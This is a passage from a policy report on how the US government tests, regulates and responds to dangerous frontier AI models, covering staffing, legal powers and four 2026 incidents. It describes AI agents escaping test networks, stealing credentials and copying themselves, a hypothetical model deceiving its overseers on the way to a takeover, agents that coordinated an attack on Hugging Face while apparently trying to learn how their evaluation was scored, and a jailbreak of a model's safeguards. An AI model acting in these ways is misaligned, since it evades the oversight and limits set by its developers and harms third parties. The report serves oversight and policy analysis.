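Mahmood's part-time reserve is a better fit for model testing, because the work comes in bursts. A cyber operator at a security company could spend a few weeks with CAISI whenever a major model arrived, and would already have a clearance. He proposes that Congress authorize $100 million for a Pentagon pilot to cover pay and clearances. But reservists may be unavailable during a serious incident, because their private employers would probably be busy with it in the same week that the government called on them.

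### Borrowing from the companies under review

The reserve also risks capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the industry it oversees. The Tech Force already works with OpenAI, Nvidia, Palantir and other companies, as SiliconANGLE's *Trump is recruiting tech personnel for government Tech Force* (2025) reports, and its managers come from the private sector. A tester who hopes to return to OpenAI in two years has a reason not to embarrass the company, and one who still works there has a stronger reason and could also gain from a bad report on a rival. Borrowed employees might also take trade secrets back to their companies, since CAISI's staff see unreleased models from competing developers.

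The government has reason to hire from AI companies because hardly anyone else has trained a frontier model or knows where its weaknesses are likely to be. UK AISI provides some evidence that the risk of conflicts of interest is manageable, since it employs former OpenAI staff and has still found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's models. But a former employee who has sold their stock is in a very different position from a current employee on loan, and the British record provides little evidence about loans.

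The ethics rules are the main safeguard, even though Mahmood lists them among the obstacles. Full-time testers should still have to sell their stock, but the government could let them defer the tax on the sale, which existing law already permits in many cases. Reservists would need to recuse themselves broadly. Someone from Google DeepMind, for example, should not work on models from Google or its American rivals, but could still usefully test Chinese models, build tests and help in emergencies. CAISI should look first to universities and security firms, whose reservists would have fewer conflicts, and should leave final judgments about a model to permanent staff.

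None of these rules would have excluded Burns for having worked at Anthropic. Conflict-of-interest rules cover what a person owns and whom they work for now. If having worked at an out-of-favor company disqualifies people, each new dispute with a company will shrink the pool of experts the government can hire.

### Can AI stretch a small staff?

Another response to the shortage is to have AI do some of the work. By August 2025, the administration hoped AI could offset its staffing losses, according to a Nextgov/FCW headline that attributed the idea to the federal chief information officer. The idea has some merit for testers. A model could pick out the passages in another model's reasoning that an evaluator should read, and it could write much of the software that runs a test.

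But AI is a poor substitute for the scarcest people. A model can't supply the classified answer to a question about bomb design, and somebody has to check whether its summary of a test is right. Reviewers are also awkwardly dependent when the best assistant available comes from the developer under review or is the model being tested. And in November 2026, 15 months after the administration expressed its hope, the White House was waiving limits so that CISA could hire hundreds of people. AI may have helped the remaining staff, but evidently not enough to replace the missing ones.

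Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues in *The AI Adoption Gap* that the government should steadily increase its use of AI now, partly because it may otherwise have to rush later. The paper warns that if agencies keep falling behind private companies, they will be unable to oversee those companies or respond to fast-moving threats. It also warns that hasty adoption could lead to unsafe systems or let outsiders undermine the government's independence.

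A large cyberattack could easily set off that rush. The president might order every agency to use AI defenses within weeks. Agencies would buy whatever was available and give AI agents broad access to their networks, because nobody would have time to work out narrower permissions. An attacker could then hijack an agent that was supposed to protect the network and use it to take the agency's files. By then the agency would depend on the system and couldn't easily switch it off.

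Some of the current delays make a rush to adopt AI more likely. Mahmood reports that agencies put off using AI agents because they lack clear security guidance, and that slow purchasing and a shortage of classified computing hold back other projects. An agency that spends two years waiting for approval misses the chance to find many of the problems through small, supervised uses before a crisis.

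Forethought suggests preparing emergency teams of AI experts whom the government could borrow in a crisis, along with simple guardrails for agencies that adopt AI in a hurry. Mahmood's reserve could supply such teams. Their members would need clearances and conflict checks beforehand, because otherwise they could spend the first three months of an emergency waiting to start work.

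## What could the government do if a model proved dangerous?

If such a team told the president that a new American model was dangerous, his options would depend on whether the developer cooperated and whether anyone outside the company already had a copy. The weakest tools are promises from the companies. The strongest are laws that let the government take a product off the market within hours, but Congress wrote them for weapons, factories and foreign enemies.

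### What the companies have promised

CAISI's testing agreements are the most likely way for officials to learn of a danger before the public does. By May 2026 they covered Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The agreements also cover released models, so CAISI can retest a model when someone finds a new way around its safeguards. A tester can phone the developer within minutes of a bad result. The developer then decides whether to delay the release, and CAISI can't overrule that decision.

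The June order also relies on cooperation. Its text in the Federal Register allows developers to ask the government whether a model under development counts as covered, but doesn't require them to. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* suggests that taking part may be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that refuses risks damage to its reputation and closer national security scrutiny. Those risks matter to a company that sells to the Pentagon but put little pressure on a developer in Hangzhou.

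The Accord concerns companies' internal practices. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers: controls on the model during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Under the schedule set on December 3, the internal team, the auditor, and an announced process for keeping models out of systems they shouldn't enter are due by December 31, 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027. The board committee's deadline is less firm, since CNA reports only that each company "will aim to" have its committee meet by that date.

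Under these terms the auditor reports to the company's board, so officials may learn nothing unless the company tells them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document names no common auditor or test method, so six companies could hire six auditors who check different things. The Accord and the testing agreements also do not cover all the same companies. Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI, but its chief executive attended the Accord's signing and did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Meta signed the Accord but was not among the five companies with testing agreements in May.

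Nobody can sue to enforce the Accord itself. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public, so a signatory that advertised controls it didn't have might face a case. Such a case would take months at least, and the model could stay on sale throughout.

### What state laws require

California and New York have made some reports compulsory. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 and generally allows 72 hours. (Illinois lawmakers have taken up frontier-model safety as well.)

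The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline for reporting it. In California, loss of control over a model counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count too, but only if its behavior shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that escapes quietly and hurts nobody may meet neither condition.

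These laws let states gather information and impose fines, up to $1 million per violation in California, but they don't let a state official shut down a model. California may forward a report to the federal government but doesn't have to. The laws may not last in their present form. The law firm Pillsbury notes that a bipartisan draft in Congress would temporarily override certain state AI laws, and that the Justice Department has joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. That suit isn't about incident reports, but a developer challenging a reporting duty might reasonably hope for the department's support too.

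### Export controls

Export controls are much faster. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can privately inform a company that it needs a license for activity that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. According to Just Security, the department has sent these "is-informed" letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to China.

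In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about two AI models. The letter required a license for any export or transfer to any foreign person, including the company's own employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The June order, issued ten days earlier, had ruled out mandatory licensing only under its own framework for early access, so it did not prevent the department from requiring a license under a different law.

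*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, and by midnight the company had disabled both models for everyone. This happened quickly partly because nobody else had to agree to the letter. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that it had no interagency review and needed none (S&P Global, 2026).

The letter's terms restricted only foreign access. Americans lost access to the models too because a company can't easily sort its users by nationality at short notice. A company that sold only to verified American citizens could in principle have kept serving them, including any who meant harm.

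Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers the legal authority "plausible". An essay on Harvard Law Review's blog finds some weak points. One rule Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence use by parties from specified countries, yet the letter covered foreigners from everywhere and didn't explain which military uses the models enabled. The regulations also exempt widely disseminated software, which might include a model already on sale. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) raises the broader question of whether laws about transferring technology reach people who merely use it.

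A company would have a hard time getting an answer from a court. Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 act from the statute that people normally use to challenge federal agencies. That leaves claims that the department went entirely beyond its powers or violated the Constitution. In *Junger v. Daley*, a case about encryption exports, a federal appeals court held in 2000 that source code is protected speech. The argument is weaker for model weights, which are long lists of numbers that people don't read. Most companies would also probably prefer two weeks of negotiation to a year of litigation.

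The practical limit is more serious. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as machines with serial numbers that inspectors can trace. A model on its developer's servers has a chokepoint of sorts because the company can turn it off, but stolen or published weights have none.

### The Defense Production Act and emergency powers

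The Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, lets the president direct private companies to meet national defense needs. In an excerpt in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the Defense Production Act* (2026), Rozenshtein distinguishes Title I, which lets the government compel a company to prioritize government orders, from Title VII, which lets the government demand information.

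Title VII is the more useful part of the Defense Production Act for judging a dangerous model. President Biden used it in 2023 to make developers report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights. President Trump rescinded that order, but a new one could require the same information. The president could sign it in a day, though useful answers might take weeks.

Title I of the Defense Production Act is poorly suited to stopping a dangerous model because its purpose is to make companies supply things. The government might use it to make a cloud company give emergency responders computing power ahead of other customers, but ordering a developer to stop serving a model would stretch the law much further. AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) quotes the policy lawyer Joel Dodge as saying that the government had never used the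 law to compel a company to provide a product it considered unsafe, or to dictate a company's terms of service. The extension in force in early 2026 ran through September, so any later use would depend on a further renewal.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block transactions in which foreigners have an interest, after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. He could use it within a day against a foreign company renting servers to run a stolen model. The law is poorly suited to an accident at an American laboratory. It also protects the exchange of "informational materials", which is partly why federal judges blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok in 2020. A developer could argue that a model's answers deserve the same protection.

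None of these laws plainly lets an official order an American company to stop running a dangerous model.

### The 2024 paper on AI emergencies

In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) asked whether the federal government could detect an AI emergency and respond in time, and worked through three scenarios.

The first is loss of control. A company uses a model to speed up its own AI research, first by two or three times and then by ten. The model can find flaws in the software that contains it and is close to being able to deceive its overseers reliably. The safety team asks for a slowdown, but management refuses because a less careful rival might get there first. Soon few people at the company understand the experiments it is running. Some employees are worried enough to tell the government but don't know whom to contact.

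In the second scenario, a developer does decide to pause, but a foreign power steals the model's weights, probably with an insider's help. In the third, a company publishes the weights of a model that its own tests showed could help with biological weapons. The company trusts its safeguards, but within a few months someone finds a cheap way around them. The paper focuses almost entirely on prevention in these two cases because no one can recall the weights once they have been copied.

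The gaps Wasil and colleagues found don't depend on their loss-of-control scenario, which ends in a machine takeover, or on the disputed assumptions they list, such as rapid acceleration once AI can do AI research. They call the particular version of the scenario they describe quite unlikely.

The detection gap exists because a developer's employees see the first signs of danger, and the government may hear about them late or never. Biden's order, then in force, required companies to report safety test results, but a company had no duty to tell anyone if a researcher noticed a dangerous ability outside a formal test. Warnings can also stall inside the government, because a junior official may not know where to send one and a senior official may not see why skill at AI research is a security problem. Officials had only begun to think about many of these risks, and they would have far fewer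 ways to respond if the model's weights got out.

Wasil and colleagues propose a response plan in which the government halts development of the model, secures its weights and convenes experts in the first 48 hours. But they don't say which law would let the government halt development.

They made ten recommendations. The table sets each beside the nearest federal step by early December 2026.

| Recommendation | Nearest federal step |
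|---|---|
| Interview developers' employees regularly | Contact with companies under CAISI's testing agreements |
| Staff a hotline with AI security experts | A CISA contact address for AI-related cyber incidents |
| Place government auditors inside companies | The Accord's auditors, whom the companies hire |
| Create an AI emergency preparedness unit | The Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates policy |
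| Increase expertise and awareness of threats | The TRAINS taskforce |
| Write plans with triggers for particular scenarios | The NSA's classified threshold, for cyber skill only |
| Hold regular drills | Two CISA exercises in 2024 |
| Protect model weights | A June 2026 memorandum on working with industry to secure data centers |
| Clarify which agency does what | The June order's division of tasks, almost all of them cyber |
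| Coordinate with other countries | Joint testing with Britain |

Most of these steps relate to the recommendation but don't fulfill it. An auditor whom the company pays and can replace is quite different from the resident inspectors at nuclear plants whom Wasil and colleagues had in mind. Detection has weakened in one respect, because the federal duty to report test results ended when Biden's order did. The interviews seem to offer the most value for the effort. The paper suggests perhaps monthly conversations with researchers at the top three to five developers, which would keep two or three officials busy.

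### An agent copies itself on a Friday night

At 9 p.m., an agent in a training run at an American company escapes its test network. It steals a customer's password for a cloud service and copies itself onto rented servers in Virginia and Singapore.

If a model copies itself outside its developer's control, how bad this is depends on what it copied. If only the program around the model got out, that program still has to send every request to the developer's servers, and the company can cut it off in minutes. If the weights got out too, the copies can run without those servers, and the developer can't switch them off. The copies would need powerful and expensive machines, which narrows the search for them.

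The developer's security staff or the cloud company would probably hear first, and the government might not hear at all that weekend. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI and other companies disclosed a series of other breakouts, often weeks or months late. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that in some cases they disclosed them only after independent researchers had found out. No federal law specifically requires a developer to report a runaway agent, and California's law may not apply because nobody is hurt. The company's lawyers would also want to know what legal protection it has if it shares information. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives some, but it was due to expire in December 2026.

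If the company decided at 11 p.m. to call the government, it could try CISA, the FBI, its contact at CAISI or someone it knows at the White House. For major cyberattacks, a 2016 presidential directive gave the FBI the lead in investigating and Homeland Security the lead in helping victims. That division works less well here, because nobody would know yet whether this was misuse by an attacker or a control incident. CAISI's staff may understand the agent best, but the center's published tasks don't include running an emergency desk.

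Somebody then has to decide whether to alert the president. Clayton could tell him directly if the warning reached Clayton. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a more dependable route, which is to let the head of an enlarged CAISI convene an emergency session of the National Security Council's senior committees and put warnings in the president's daily intelligence briefing.

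The quickest way to stop the copy in Virginia is for the cloud company to suspend the stolen account, which it can do without anyone's permission. If it hesitates, the FBI can ask a judge for a warrant. In 2021 the FBI used one to delete hackers' backdoors from hundreds of American computers running Microsoft's email software, without asking the owners first. But a warrant requires evidence of a crime, and computer-crime law depends largely on what a person intended, so a judge might have to decide at short notice whether a break-in that no human intended is a crime.

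If the agent reaches civilian federal agencies' machines, CISA can direct the agencies to disconnect them. If it reaches machines in Singapore, American officials can only ask for them to be disconnected. A Commerce Department letter would not help, since the developer already wants the agent stopped. No agency has a general power to order a shutdown, although Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes a 2026 bill that would give Homeland Security that power.

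By Saturday morning several jobs still have no clear owner:

- searching for copies on the servers of companies that haven't noticed anything
- warning other developers and likely victims, perhaps before anyone has repaired the flaw the agent used
- deciding whether the developer may restart its training run
- judging when no copy is left, so that the emergency is over

CISA is the natural candidate for the first two because it already works with cloud companies and utilities. The other two require people who understand the model, and for now the developer would make both judgments about its own product.

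### Plans, exercises and reporting channels

The federal government has some arrangements for AI incidents, mostly for cybersecurity. In 2024, CISA held two tabletop exercises in which more than 150 participants talked through imaginary incidents. It used the lessons to write a playbook for its partnership with private companies, published in January 2025. CISA (2025) says the playbook explains how partners can voluntarily share information and what the agency will do with it. The exercises came before the playbook, so they did not test it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Launches Playbook to Boost AI Cybersecurity Collaboration*, the playbook excludes safety concerns involving risks to human life, health, property or the environment, which are the harms that would make an AI incident a catastrophe.

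The AI Action Plan called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), where companies and agencies would exchange warnings about AI security. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the plan assigned it to Homeland Security, CAISI and the National Cyber Director's office. In February 2026 the center was still the subject of an "ongoing policy dialogue" with no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). A private association had already launched a body with the same name at the Kennedy Space Center, as AI-ISAC's *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025) announced.

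Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws, is further along because its software has been running since August. In the Friday night scenario above, it could speed up the repair of the flaw the agent used to escape, but finding the agent is not part of its job.

Agencies also practice for attacks on their own networks. In October 2026 the council of federal information security chiefs was preparing its second governmentwide tabletop exercise, according to MeriTalk's *Federal CISO*. The council's acting head, Michael Duffy, warned that agencies won't have time to "quickly pivot when something happens". He did not say whether the exercise would include a runaway AI agent.

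Systems for reporting AI incidents are still being developed. In November the Super Intelligence Force discussed national standards for developers' safety incident reports and ways for utilities and banks to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* describes a new Homeland Security council for infrastructure companies that lacks its predecessor's liability protections. Without them, a hospital's security chief may share less than before.

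*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), recommends regular exercises with companies and nonprofits and a standing process for reviewing incidents. An exercise would be especially easy to arrange. CISA and CAISI could run the Friday night case unannounced, using real phone numbers, and learn by Saturday which calls went unanswered.

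### Would emergency powers do more harm than good?

One objection to giving officials stronger powers is that they would use those powers for other purposes. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act unless Anthropic allowed unrestricted military use of its models, including uses the company considered unsafe. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk, which a federal judge later called "Orwellian", Tom's Hardware reports. Grabow (2026) argues in *The Defense Production Act* that presidents of both parties have turned the act into a general tool for favoring industries by defining national defense more and more broadly.

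Stronger powers could also stop useful work. If officials cut off a model because it is good at finding software flaws, the hospitals and banks that use it to find their own flaws lose it too. Companies also can't plan around unpredictable orders. Gold reports that, separately from the letter to Anthropic, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of its latest model.

Supporters of stronger preparation have proposed several safeguards. Wasil and colleagues want the government to set triggers in advance and limit any controls on publishing weights to the few models that pose a credible national security risk. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the White House first review what the Defense Production Act and the emergency economic powers already allow, then ask Congress for new authority only to fill gaps. CNAS would keep mandatory testing as a fallback if voluntary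 arrangements fail, and would have officials report regularly to Congress. Rozenshtein argues that Congress should set the rules for military AI so that neither side can dictate them in a contract dispute.

Advance triggers are the most valuable of these, because they make it harder to single out a company that has angered the president. They work only if someone outside the White House can check them, but the current threshold for covered models is classified. The Defense Production Act's expiry date has done little to restrain it, since Congress has extended the law many times. An expiry date for each order would probably do more. If a shutdown lapsed after a week unless officials gave a judge written reasons to continue it, they could still act at short notice, and a company with a safe model would have a way to get it back into use.

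## How did the government perform when it was tested in 2026?

Federal officials faced four AI emergencies or near-emergencies in 2026. The June letter to Anthropic was their response to one of them. The others were the arrival of Claude Mythos in April, the attack on Hugging Face in July, and OpenAI's disclosure in September that its agents had probed government websites. The same questions apply to each: who noticed the problem, how long the response took, who supplied the technical judgment, what officials decided, and whether that judgment shaped the decision.

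### April: Mythos and the banks

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7. It gave the model to about 40 organizations under a program called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers found them.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of the largest banks that same day, according to CBS News' *Fed Chair Jerome Powell, Treasury's Bessent and top bank CEOs met*. They were lucky that most of the bank chiefs were already in Washington for other meetings, as Reuters' *Bessent, Powell warn CEOs of cyber risks posed by Anthropic's AI model* (2026) reports. Anthropic had also been discussing the model with the government. The officials warned the banks quickly, though IFP may be right to call the meeting impromptu.

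The White House's interagency task force, which IFP considers hasty, is harder to judge. A Treasury spokesman told CBS News that the group was "ongoing" and had begun carrying out the first phases of a plan, but his statement gave no details.

Accounts also differ on who kept Mythos off the market. Anthropic presented this as its own decision. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, told Fox News that officials were taking every step they could, including having Anthropic hold back the public release until they had clarified everything (Gökkoyun and Zengin Okay, 2026, *Bessent ve Powell, Anthropic'in yapay zeka modeli Mythos'un siber risklerini bankalarla görüştü*). Both accounts could be true, since the company and the officials both wanted to delay the release that week.

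Getting the model to the agencies that needed it took much longer. On April 21, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the NSA was using Mythos and that CAISI was reportedly testing it, while CISA had received only a briefing. The administration had created part of the difficulty by ordering all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the Pentagon's dispute with the company over military uses. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) describes White House officials negotiating for access to Mythos by mid-April, while the government was trying to blacklist it. Staff losses may also have slowed CISA down, though Axios could not establish that.

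CISA got full access to Mythos Preview in about the second week of June, nine weeks after the announcement. A U.S. official told Defense One that the National Cyber Director's office still had not set clear terms for using the model (*CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*, 2026). CISA issued its directive on repairing high-risk flaws at almost the same time, so it can hardly have learned much from Mythos while drafting the directive.

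The Federal Reserve waited even longer. It had no access for at least three months after warning the banks, and in late July it was unclear whether it had gained any, according to *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026). Meanwhile, other institutions had started patching their systems. A bank in Anthropic's program could therefore know more about the threat than the regulator that had warned it.

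Anthropic noticed the danger in April and made the first technical assessment of it. The NSA and CAISI may have confirmed that assessment, but their findings are not public. Officials used the assessment well when they warned the banks, but they took months to give the government's own defenders the tool the warning was about.

### June: a phone call and a shutdown

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of its next model, Fable 5 for the general public and Mythos 5 for vetted organizations only. Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

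The government had a chance to object before Fable's launch. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government joined UK AISI and several private groups in testing the model's safeguards in the preceding weeks, for thousands of hours in total, and then explicitly approved the release. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), an administration official said the company had known someone might get around the safeguards and released the model anyway. Both accounts could be true, because officials could have approved the release and later decided that Anthropic had played down its risks. A written approval process would have shown whether officials approved the release and what they had been told about its risks.

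Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a jailbreak for Fable, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials about it on Thursday, June 11. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that he brought it up on a call scheduled for an unrelated subject. Cai and Haslett (2026), in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, were told that Amazon was answering a request from the administration for feedback. If the second account is right, officials had an informal warning system that worked, rather than finding out by chance as the first account implies. At least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

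On Friday morning Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and others met to discuss the model. Officials consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof", Cai and Haslett report. Around 1 p.m. they gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a series of calls that the bypass was narrow, but did not persuade them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent his export control letter late that afternoon. When Amodei called to say the letter would force the models offline for everyone, Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Users lost access to Fable at about 10 p.m.

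### Was the technical judgment sound?

Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software flaws, and it also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to older models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws, and that every model the company tried could write the exploit, including its small Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions any defender would ask. Other cybersecurity experts made a similar point in an open letter.

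Officials maintained that the jailbreak unlocked dangerous abilities. They may also have had information that outsiders lacked. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* relays a Semafor report that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. The basis for that suspicion is unclear, and Anthropic says nobody raised it during the calls.

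Most of the public technical evidence favors Anthropic, but Anthropic produced most of that evidence and gave Moussouris the report she reviewed. The NSA was not neutral either. It had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out, according to a Washington Post report relayed by Herrera and Nolan. The administration had approved 111 organizations to use Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic says it cut off a telecommunications company quickly when the government asked.

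CAISI should have weighed these claims and had tested the model itself, but Transformer describes its part in the decision as peripheral. The officials on the Friday calls came mostly from the White House, the Treasury and the senior ranks of Commerce. Chris Fall, then CAISI's director, held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday, after the models had been offline for more than two days.

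CAISI had more influence on how the restriction ended. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington and offered changes to its safeguards, but CAISI and the NSA said the changes weren't good enough, a U.S. official told Axios. The company made further fixes, including a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests). The classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refuses more harmless coding requests. Several agency heads then approved the changes. Commerce let selected American organizations use Mythos 5 from June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30.

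Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought that of the old ones on June 12, its advice would not have supported such a drastic step. But CAISI could have thought the safeguards strong overall and still wanted one weakness fixed, which would be consistent with the official's account. CAISI has not published its findings, so both accounts of them come from parties to the dispute.

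Officials got some lasting benefits from the dispute. In his letter lifting the controls, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to tell the government about malicious activity and to work with it on standards for future releases, according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. The company also promised earlier access to its most capable models, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for the testers' research. CAISI could use all of these, but they depend on one company keeping promises it made while its main products were at stake.

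Paying customers and defenders looking for flaws in their own systems lost access to the models for 18 days. In Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US crackdown, source says* (2026), Jimmy Goodrich, a University of California researcher on technology and security, called the order "not well thought-out" because it barred even Anthropic's British and Canadian employees from their research. Nobody can say whether an attacker would have used Fable during that period if it had stayed online.

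### The delay of GPT-5.6

The government treated OpenAI's next model more gently. The White House asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners, and OpenAI complied (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). OpenAI said such a process should not become "the long-term default". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

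The wider release was still on hold on July 3, and OpenAI was having daily technical discussions with officials. Transformer says that CAISI was only peripherally involved in this decision too. The administration cited the model's advanced capabilities but has not published a test result or threshold that explains why the wider release of GPT-5.6 had to wait or why it could later go ahead.

Officials improved on their handling of Fable by making a request, which is less disruptive than an export order, and by making it before the full launch instead of three days after. But OpenAI couldn't see what Anthropic and the White House were discussing, so it had little way of knowing what would satisfy officials. Other developers planning a release that summer would have had the same problem.

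### July: the attack on Hugging Face

In the first two cases, officials worried about what people might do with a model, but in July OpenAI's own agents broke into another company, Hugging Face. The attack ran from July 11 to 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI concluded on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible. It said so publicly the next day.

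The fullest explanations came from OpenAI and two private groups, METR and Redwood Research, which published reports on August 26. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents in a hacking evaluation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. About 700 of them joined the attack. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), METR concluded that these agents' main goal seemed to be understanding how the evaluation was scored.

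The easiest federal responses to document came from Congress. The House Science Committee's July hearing happened to fall the day after OpenAI's disclosure. Obernolte said there that the "loss of control at OpenAI" underscored the urgency of CAISI's mission, FedScoop reports. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (September 2026). Neither step could help contain the agents; OpenAI had moved to contain them by July 20.

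The executive branch's response is much less clear. The FBI routinely investigates break-ins at American companies but rarely discusses open investigations, and CISA may have helped Hugging Face privately. CAISI had no known duty to investigate accidents. In October, NIST, the NSA and CISA issued their joint guidance on control incidents, which fits this case closely. They may have written it in response to the attack, but they could also have started it earlier.

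Private parties noticed the attack, identified the agents and explained their behavior. OpenAI decided what to do about its own training. Government investigators could have examined the same records without needing the company's consent, and looked into whether other developers had the same weakness.

### September: the government as a target

Around September 25, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed U.S. government websites over the summer. Probing a site means looking for ways in, not necessarily getting in. Hours later the company paused training of its latest models, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (September 2026).

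Federal agencies had a better chance of noticing this case than the earlier ones, because the traffic reached their own computers. It is unclear whether they did. An agency might have logged the probes but mistaken them for the automated scanning that every public website receives. If so, its defenses could have worked without anyone learning that a developer had lost track of its agents.

The pause was OpenAI's decision. The government's most visible response to the summer's incidents was the Accord, signed four days after the disclosure, in which Trump asked companies for "tremendous self-policing". The administration has not said how it will monitor the companies, according to the Associated Press article carried by ABC News. Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force five days later. Neither step publicly assigned anyone to find out what the agents had done on the government's sites.

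### Fast decisions, slow knowledge

| Case | From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos | Announcement, April 7 | Meeting with bank chiefs, April 7 | Same day |
| Mythos | Announcement, April 7 | CISA's full access, about June 9 | About 9 weeks |
| Mythos | Meeting with bank chiefs, April 7 | Federal Reserve's access, date unknown | At least 3 months |
| Fable | Amazon's warning, June 11 | Export control letter, June 12 | 1 day |
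| Fable | Export control letter, June 12 | End of controls, June 30 | 18 days |
| Hugging Face | Start of attack, July 11 | OpenAI identifies its agents, July 20 | 9 days |
| Hugging Face | OpenAI's disclosure, July 21 | Federal guidance on control incidents, October | At least 10 weeks |
| Government sites | Probing, summer | OpenAI's disclosure, about September 25 | Weeks or months |

Senior officials could act within a day once they were aware of an issue, but the government took weeks or months to get access to models and to understand what had happened. In all four cases, a company gave the first public or private warning that officials are known to have acted on. The clearest example of government testers affecting an outcome is the rejection of Anthropic's first fixes in June, which came after the main decision.

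Four cases are too few to support a general verdict, and they are not a fair sample. All of them concern computer security, so they provide almost no evidence of how the government would handle a model that helps people make biological weapons. Two involve Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the administration. The table also includes only cases that became public. If CAISI found a serious weakness in an unreleased model and the developer quietly fixed it, that success would not appear. Neither would intelligence warnings that reached the president in a classified briefing.

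The record of the June case depends especially heavily on anonymous officials and people close to the companies, who had reasons to blame each other. They disagree even about whether Amodei was at a wellness retreat when the White House first called, and Anthropic denies that he was. The government had not published its order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* examined it, so early analysis had to rely on Anthropic's description. The dates are fairly solid because company statements and several news organizations agree on them, but the motives are much less certain.

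### What happened to CAISI's independence

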